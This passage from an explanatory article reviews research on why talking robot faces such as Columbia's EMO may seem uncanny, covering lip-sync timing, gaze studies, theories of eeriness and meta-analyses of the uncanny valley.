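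Tracking where people look also understates how much they take in from the lips, because they can see a mouth without looking directly at it. The best-known evidence that seeing lips affects hearing is the McGurk effect, which the psychologist Harry McGurk described with John MacDonald in 1976. In a typical demonstration, a video shows a mouth saying "ga" while the loudspeaker plays "ba", and many people hear "da".

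Researchers who later tracked viewers' eyes during the illusion found that it was just as strong wherever on the face people looked, and that it persisted even when they looked well away from the face. People don't seem to need to look directly at the lips to understand ordinary speech either. Viktorsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers recognised words about equally well at different noise levels, provided they looked within 10 degrees of the centre of the speaker's mouth. In the conversations recorded by Vehlen and colleagues, the partner's entire face was only about 8 degrees tall, so someone looking into the partner's eyes was always close enough to use the lips. This may be why people who watched the mouth more did not remember more sentences in the memory task.

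Columbia's claim is about attention, which is harder to test than gaze. A listener might look at a robot's eyes while attending to its lips, and an eye tracker would record only the eyes. Perhaps half of people's attention does go to the lips, but the 1998 experiment did not measure attention.

Peripheral vision is blurry but still detects movement well. A person looking at EMO's eyes might therefore notice lips that move at the wrong moment but miss a thin gap between lips that should be shut, though nobody has tested this on EMO.

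The McGurk effect is good evidence that lips matter for understanding speech, but it doesn't show that mismatched lips cause unease. It even gives some reason to doubt that people always notice bad lip sync and dislike it. The demonstration pairs a "b" sound with an open mouth, which is roughly what would happen if EMO failed to close its lips on that sound. Hu and colleagues expect viewers to spot such a fault quickly and feel discomfort, but some viewers might hear the wrong consonant and notice nothing odd about the face. In a whole sentence, the other words would usually help them hear the right consonant.

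### Where people look when a robot talks

Hu and colleagues report no eye tracking of people watching EMO, so it is unknown how long people would look at its mouth. They might look at it more than at a human mouth because it is new and strange, but EMO's eyes could also draw their attention away from it. The review *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of someone talking. Viewers looked more at the eyes and less at the mouth when the speaker looked straight into the camera.

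Researchers who tracked people's eyes with other robots mainly studied how people feel about the robot as a whole. In *I Can See It in Your Eyes*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) had people chat and play a geography game with Furhat, a robot head, in three sessions several days apart. They gave it three different faces, some more humanlike than others. During the chats, people who looked away from the robot more tended to find it more uncanny. Over the three sessions, participants looked at it more and found it less uncanny, according to the summary in *Robotic gaze and human views*. This is a small reason to doubt Lipson's warning that robots with badly moving faces will "forever" remain uncanny.

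Other experiments had the opposite result. Perugia and colleagues describe one in which people talked with a girl and with an android built to look like a girl, and looked more at the android's eyes than at the girl's. The experimenters suggested that long looks could be a sign of uncanniness. People may stare at a face because it is strange or look away because it is unpleasant, so how much they look does not by itself show how they feel.

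### From half of gaze to half of the problem

Lipson said in The Debrief that lip motion is "half of the problem". Even if half of people's gaze goes to the mouth, his conclusion follows only if each part of a face causes unease in proportion to how long people look at it.

That assumption leads to strange results. Going by the figures from Vehlen and colleagues, the lips would be 10 to 15 per cent of the problem and the eyes nearly half of it. The lips would also become a bigger part of the problem whenever somebody turned up the music, even though the robot had not changed. For the viewer in the 1998 experiment who never looked at the mouth, the lips would not be a problem however badly they moved.

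The time people spend looking at a speaker's lips can understate how much the lips disturb them. If people can see a mouth well enough for it to change what they hear while they look elsewhere, they may find it disturbing without looking at it directly. Experiments with robots also suggest that unease can change where people look, so it isn't safe to assume that looking causes the unease.

Lipson was giving an opinion in an email and may not have meant "half" as a measurement. His broader point that lips deserve attention is much better supported. Listeners in conversation look at the mouth between a tenth and a third of the time and can usually see it for most of the rest, so they have many chances to notice mistakes in its movement. They have at least as many chances to notice the eyes, and Science News Explores found EMO's eyes still a bit jerky.

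## What experiments say makes a talking face eerie

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a nearly human face can seem eerie. These explanations predict different reactions to EMO, and one implies that better lip-syncing could make its face more disturbing.

### Three explanations

Alexander Diel, commenting on EMO for Science News Explores, raised prediction error as one explanation. People are very sensitive to facial cues, so even a small departure from the way faces normally move can make them sense that something is wrong. If this is the cause, viewers could feel uneasy whenever EMO fails to close its lips on a "b" or its eyes jerk. Much depends on what viewers expect. Blue skin may lead them to expect less of EMO than of an android, but fluent speech may raise their expectations again.

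Another explanation is perceptual mismatch, a conflict between features that differ in realism, such as human skin with enlarged eyes or a robot's head with a human voice. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, describe a formula that a researcher called Moore proposed for it:

affinity = probability − (sensitivity × tension)

In the model, probability is how likely such a figure is to occur, and tension is the conflict between its mismatched features. Sensitivity varies from person to person. Researchers who later tested the model replaced probability with how familiar the figure seems. If mismatch causes the eeriness, EMO's lifelike lips could be a problem, because the rest of its face is bluish and its eyes move jerkily.

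The oldest explanation is category uncertainty. In 1906 the psychologist Ernst Jentsch described the uncanny as being unable to tell whether an object is alive. By that account, people have little reason to find EMO eerie, because hardly anyone would wonder whether a blue head without a body is a person, even if its lips were better. The more realistic heads that Hu's company makes would be more likely to seem eerie.

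Experiments have supported mismatched realism better than category uncertainty as an explanation for eeriness. In *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, 548 people categorised and rated humans, animals and objects of varying realism. The uncanny effect grew when a figure's features were less consistent in realism, but not when its category was less certain. In a review by Kätsyri and colleagues, all four relevant studies also supported the idea that inconsistent realism causes unease.

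Diel and MacDorman compared nine kinds of theory in one experiment. They showed 136 people pictures of ordinary faces, cats and houses, and versions in which parts such as the eyes and mouth were upside down. Other pictures showed distorted faces, diseased body parts and unfamiliar invented objects. Participants rated how eerie and cold each picture seemed, and the researchers counted how many of the nine significant results each theory had predicted.

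Category uncertainty predicted only three of the nine, or five in a version that gives extra weight to the boundaries between human and non-human and between living and lifeless. Mismatch predicted six. Configural processing, the idea that people perceive a face as a pattern of relations between its features, predicted eight. The researchers acknowledge that these scores depend partly on which hypotheses they chose to test. They did not include theories about violated expectations, which are close to prediction error, and they used only still images, so they could not test movement or speech.

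Configural processing is a reason to take seriously Martina Mara's point about the consistency of the whole face. If viewers perceive a face as a pattern, engineers cannot assume that improving the lips will improve the whole face.

### Whether the valley appears in the data

Diel and Mara have each helped to pool the results of earlier experiments, with rather different conclusions. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, combined 247 effects from 72 studies. They put them all on one scale, called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

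g = (one average rating − the other average rating) ÷ typical spread of the ratings

The pooled effect size was 1.01, and by convention 0.8 is large. On average, figures that researchers expected to fall in the valley scored much worse than those they expected to fall outside it.

The true effect is probably smaller. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise suitable studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect. Most of the missing results were non-significant, so including them would probably have lowered the average further.

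The number also combines two comparisons. The climb out of the valley, from an almost human figure to a real person, had an average effect of 1.34. The drop into it, from a less humanlike figure to an almost human one, averaged 0.64. People may rate a human above an android for reasons other than eeriness, such as the human seeming friendlier or more intelligent, so the drop is the better test of Mori's idea. Its effect is still medium-sized.

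Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, analyzed only real robots, which people had met or seen in photographs, videos or virtual reality. They gathered 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Every study used the Godspeed questionnaire, which asks people to rate a robot's human likeness and likeability, usually from 1 to 5.

To look for a valley, the team fitted a curve of this form, where h is human likeness and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data:

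likeability = a + b₁h + b₂h² + b₃h³

The fitted curve rose and then levelled off about three quarters of the way along the human-likeness scale, although it could have fallen and risen again, as Mori's does. But hardly any robots were in the region where Mori expected a drop. The median rating for human likeness was 2.61, and almost no averages were above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, a small robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the valley.

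The two analyses are compatible. Diel and colleagues included altered photographs and computer-generated faces, which experimenters can make as humanlike as they want, whereas realistic robots are expensive and rare. Only one of the papers they analyzed had people meet robots or androids in person, and the effect was not significant. The evidence for a valley is therefore fairly good for pictures and animation but limited for physical robots, especially those met in person.

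The analyses also measured different reactions. Likeability is a doubtful substitute for eeriness because people can like a character and still find it uncanny. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*, whom viewers can feel warmly toward even if they find the animation unsettling. They recommend asking directly whether a figure is eerie, creepy or strange. Even if people had called EMO likeable, they might still have found it eerie.

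### Speech that is out of time with the lips

In the experiment most relevant to EMO's lip sync, Tinwell, Grimshaw and Abdel Nabi compared Barney, a character from the video game *Half-Life 2*, with a real man on video (*The effect of onset asynchrony in audio-visual speech and the Uncanny Valley*, 2015). Each said "the cat sat on the mat" with a neutral expression. The researchers made five versions of each clip, with the sound in time, early or late, and showed all ten in random order to 113 male students. The students rated each face from 1 to 9 for human likeness and for familiarity, where 1 meant very strange.

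| Timing of the sound | Man: familiarity | Character: familiarity | Man: human likeness | Character: human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds early | 6.19 | 3.97 | 7.81 | 3.90 |
| 0.2 seconds early | 6.43 | 4.18 | 7.89 | 4.13 |
| In time | 7.00 | 4.59 | 8.35 | 4.55 |
| 0.2 seconds late | 6.76 | 4.47 | 8.15 | 4.35 |
| 0.4 seconds late | 6.34 | 4.06 | 7.83 | 3.96 |

Both faces seemed strangest when the sound came 0.4 seconds early. At an offset of 0.2 seconds, they seemed significantly stranger when the sound was early than when it was late. A robot with slow motors could have this problem if its lips lag behind the sound from a loudspeaker.

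Bad timing had much less effect than whether viewers saw the man or the character. Sound that came 0.4 seconds early lowered the character's familiarity by 0.62 points, about a third of the typical spread in the ratings. Even with perfect timing, the character scored 2.41 points below the man, about 1.35 times the spread.

The man's familiarity rating fell by 0.81 points with the same mistiming, slightly more than the character's, but the effect of timing did not differ significantly between the two faces. Mistimed speech therefore seems strange on any face, however human it looks. This is encouraging for Columbia's engineers, because fixing the timing could help wherever EMO falls on Mori's curve. But it is poor evidence for the uncanny valley, which concerns faces that are almost human.

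The industry standard for television allows sound to run up to 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. Tinwell and colleagues suggest that virtual characters need stricter timing, but their results do not really support this. They tested no shift smaller than 200 milliseconds, and viewers were no more sensitive to timing with the character than with the man. A shift of 200 milliseconds is about six frames of EMO's video, so the experiment cannot show whether viewers would mind an error of one or two frames.

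The students also did not rate eeriness. "Strange" is related to it, but Diel and colleagues found no significant uncanny valley effect for measures of familiarity in their pooled data. The safest reading is that mistimed lips made both faces seem stranger and less human, and may have made them eerier.

### Faces and voices that do not match

A talking face may seem eerie even with perfectly timed lips if the voice seems to belong to a different kind of speaker. In a 2011 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, which Kätsyri and colleagues describe, people saw a robot or human face and heard a synthetic or human voice. A human face with a synthetic voice and a robot face with a human voice both seemed eerier than the faces with matching voices.

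In the experiment by Mitchell's team, the same face and the same voice were less eerie in one pairing than in another, so neither could be the whole cause of the unease. But the team used only one robot and one human, and something peculiar to those two could have affected the result. When Diel and colleagues pooled studies that mismatched faces and voices, they found no significant effect overall. The idea that a mismatch causes eeriness therefore has some support but is far from settled.

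When people hear a voice without seeing a face, they tend to prefer one that sounds human. In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) asked 95 adults to rate human voices, IBM's synthetic Watson voice and the voice of the robot Sophia. Participants found humanlike synthetic voices less eerie and more likeable. Participants in *Robot Voices in Daily Life* also found humanlike voices more pleasant and less eerie than mechanical ones, and they imagined a more humanlike robot when they heard a realistic voice.

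Someone who hears a natural voice and then sees EMO's blue silicone head may notice a mismatch even if every lip movement is on time. A more mechanical voice might suit the face better but sound worse by itself. No one has tested which voice would make EMO seem less eerie.

### Whether movement makes it worse

The evidence is mixed on Mori's idea that movement deepens the valley. In the studies Mara and colleagues analysed, people rated moving robots as more humanlike than static ones but no more or less likeable. Movement did not change the shape of the curve either.

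This null result is weaker than it looks, because only 19 of the 131 evaluations involved a static robot and few of the robots were humanlike enough to be near the valley. The assistants who coded the studies also often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 or more for most other details. However, Mara and colleagues note that earlier experiments had rarely confirmed Mori's claim about movement.

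Whether a figure moves may matter less than whether its movement looks right. Diel and colleagues found a significant effect in studies that distorted natural movement, for example by changing how a figure walked. In *Uncanny behaviour in survival horror games* (Tinwell, Grimshaw and Williams, 2010), 100 people rated clips of twelve virtual characters and one human. The researchers concluded that features of motion and sound exaggerated the uncanny effect, but the characters also differed in ways other than movement.

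In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023) report an experiment closer to EMO's situation. Sixty-four people rated synchronous and asynchronous emotional expressions on human, android and computer-generated faces. They rated the asynchronous ones as more uncanny on all three kinds of face, except when the computer-generated face was angry.

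Turning the faces upside down weakened this effect for angry humans and happy androids. People find it harder to perceive an upside-down face as a whole, so Diel, Sato and colleagues take this as a sign of configural processing. But inversion did not weaken the effect for every emotion and every kind of face, and the faces were showing emotions, not speaking. The experiment gives good reason to worry that a face with mismatched movements will look eerie, but it does not show how eerie lifelike lips and jerky eyes would look together.

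### Expressive robots in 2026

Two studies published in 2026 tested live, talking robots, but we can learn little about the uncanny valley from either. In *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, Schwarz, Spanknebel and colleagues (2026) studied whether the robot Ameca could play a patient in medical training. They copied human expressions onto Ameca's face, which has 13 motors, and onto a virtual avatar. Forty people, mostly nurses, tried to identify emotions in photographs of a human, the avatar and the robot. They also watched Ameca speak in person. Then they rated the robot and avatar from 1 to 7 on eight words, including "eerie", "creepy" and "likable".

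Participants rated Ameca more favorably than the avatar on nearly every word. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that a robot's physical presence can make it more socially attractive, but the comparison was uneven because participants had seen Ameca move and talk and had seen the avatar only in photographs. They also did not rate the human or a less humanlike robot, and tracing an uncanny valley requires ratings for at least three levels of human likeness. Ameca could therefore have been deep in the valley and still have scored better than the avatar if the avatar was even creepier.

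Speech and movement can make a robot's expressions easier to recognise, whether or not they make them eerier. In photographs, 12.5 per cent of people recognised anger on Ameca's face, compared with 65 per cent on the human's. Recognition improved when Ameca spoke and moved.

The other study is the brain experiment that Ayaz, de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu described for general readers in August. The full paper, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), reports how people react when a robot behaves badly in conversation. The researchers measured trust, influence on decisions, brain activity and the hormone oxytocin, but their abstract reports no measure of eeriness.

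In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each of 50 men spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden person controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh". For the rest, it stayed still and gave none of these cues, but otherwise said the same things.

The men chatted with Pepper, chose items for survival on a desert island and ranked paintings. Pepper then argued for a different survival item and criticised the rankings. It behaved well in two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, gave irrelevant or illogical replies and asked the men to repeat themselves. A sensor on the forehead recorded brain activity, and the researchers took saliva samples to measure oxytocin.

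Pepper's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half once it began making errors. With the expressive version, activity also rose in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds. Participants with higher oxytocin during its errors trusted the robot less, though people usually associate the hormone with bonding. Ayaz and colleagues interpret this as suspicion, while the abstract uses the more cautious term "vigilance". They inferred suspicion from the hormone and the loss of trust, and did not measure it separately.

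The universities' accounts differ on whether expressiveness made trust fall further. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both robots, but that the loss affected people's decisions only with the expressive one. In the main experiment, the errors always came last, when participants may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues say further analyses with a varied order gave "small, directionally consistent support".

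Pepper is a cartoonish robot, and its mistakes were in what it said and when it said it. The experiment suggests that people may react worse to bad behavior from an expressive robot, which would matter if EMO held conversations. It gives no reason to think a badly shaped "w" would have the same effect.

### Smooth lips and jerky eyes

If EMO's lips improve while its eyes stay jerky, viewers could feel less uneasy, about the same or more uneasy.

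Correcting a robot's lip movements should make it less eerie, since mistimed speech makes even a real person seem stranger. If prediction error causes the unease, lips that move as expected remove one error, though the eyes still produce others. The benefit may be modest, because better timing helped only a little in the video-game experiment. But some robots move only their jaws, which is a cruder fault than bad timing, and fixing it might help more.

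Better lip sync might hardly reduce unease if the eyes are the main problem. In their meta-analysis, Diel and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Schein and Gray, who found that changes to the eyes had an especially strong effect on uncanniness. In Tinwell, Abdel Nabi and Charlton (2013), *Perception of psychopathy and the Uncanny Valley in virtual characters*, viewers found characters most uncanny when they did not look startled but should have. Lip sync alone would not add that missing reaction.

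Lipson's view that "it's the lips" is therefore hard to defend as a general rule, but the evidence for the eyes also has a weakness. In *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots*, Strathearn and Ma point out that an experiment on how long people examine the eyes and mouth used still images, which can't show mistimed lip movements. They also cite research in which poor jaw and lip movement increased the uncanny effect, and criticize many studies for using virtual humans instead of physical robots. Nobody appears to have compared bad lips with bad eyes on the same talking robot.

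Better lips could also make EMO's remaining faults more noticeable. People become less tolerant of odd features as a face becomes more realistic. Diel and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers accepted a narrower range of facial proportions on more human faces, and another in which exaggerated expressions looked stranger on more realistic faces. If lifelike lips lead viewers to judge EMO as they would a person, those viewers may notice eye movements they would have excused in a machine. However, those experiments varied the realism of the whole face, so better lips alone may have a weaker effect.

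Moore's formula shows how all three outcomes are possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better lips raise EMO's familiarity from 0.4 to 0.5, but that the contrast with its eyes raises the tension from 0.2 to 0.4. The result depends on how sensitive the viewer is to mismatches:

| Viewer's sensitivity | Affinity before | Affinity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | More comfortable |
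| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Less comfortable |

The same improvement pleases some viewers and disturbs others. Averaging their answers could hide both reactions, so it would help to report how widely the answers vary.

Researchers could adapt Mitchell's design to find out which outcome is most common. They would film EMO with every combination of smooth or jerky lips and smooth or jerky eyes, then ask people how eerie each version is. If each fault simply adds to prediction error, smooth lips should reduce eeriness whatever the eyes do. If mismatch matters most, smooth lips should reduce eeriness when the eyes are also smooth but increase it when the eyes are jerky. If the main cause is doubt about whether EMO is human, all four versions should get similar scores, because its skin is blue in every one.
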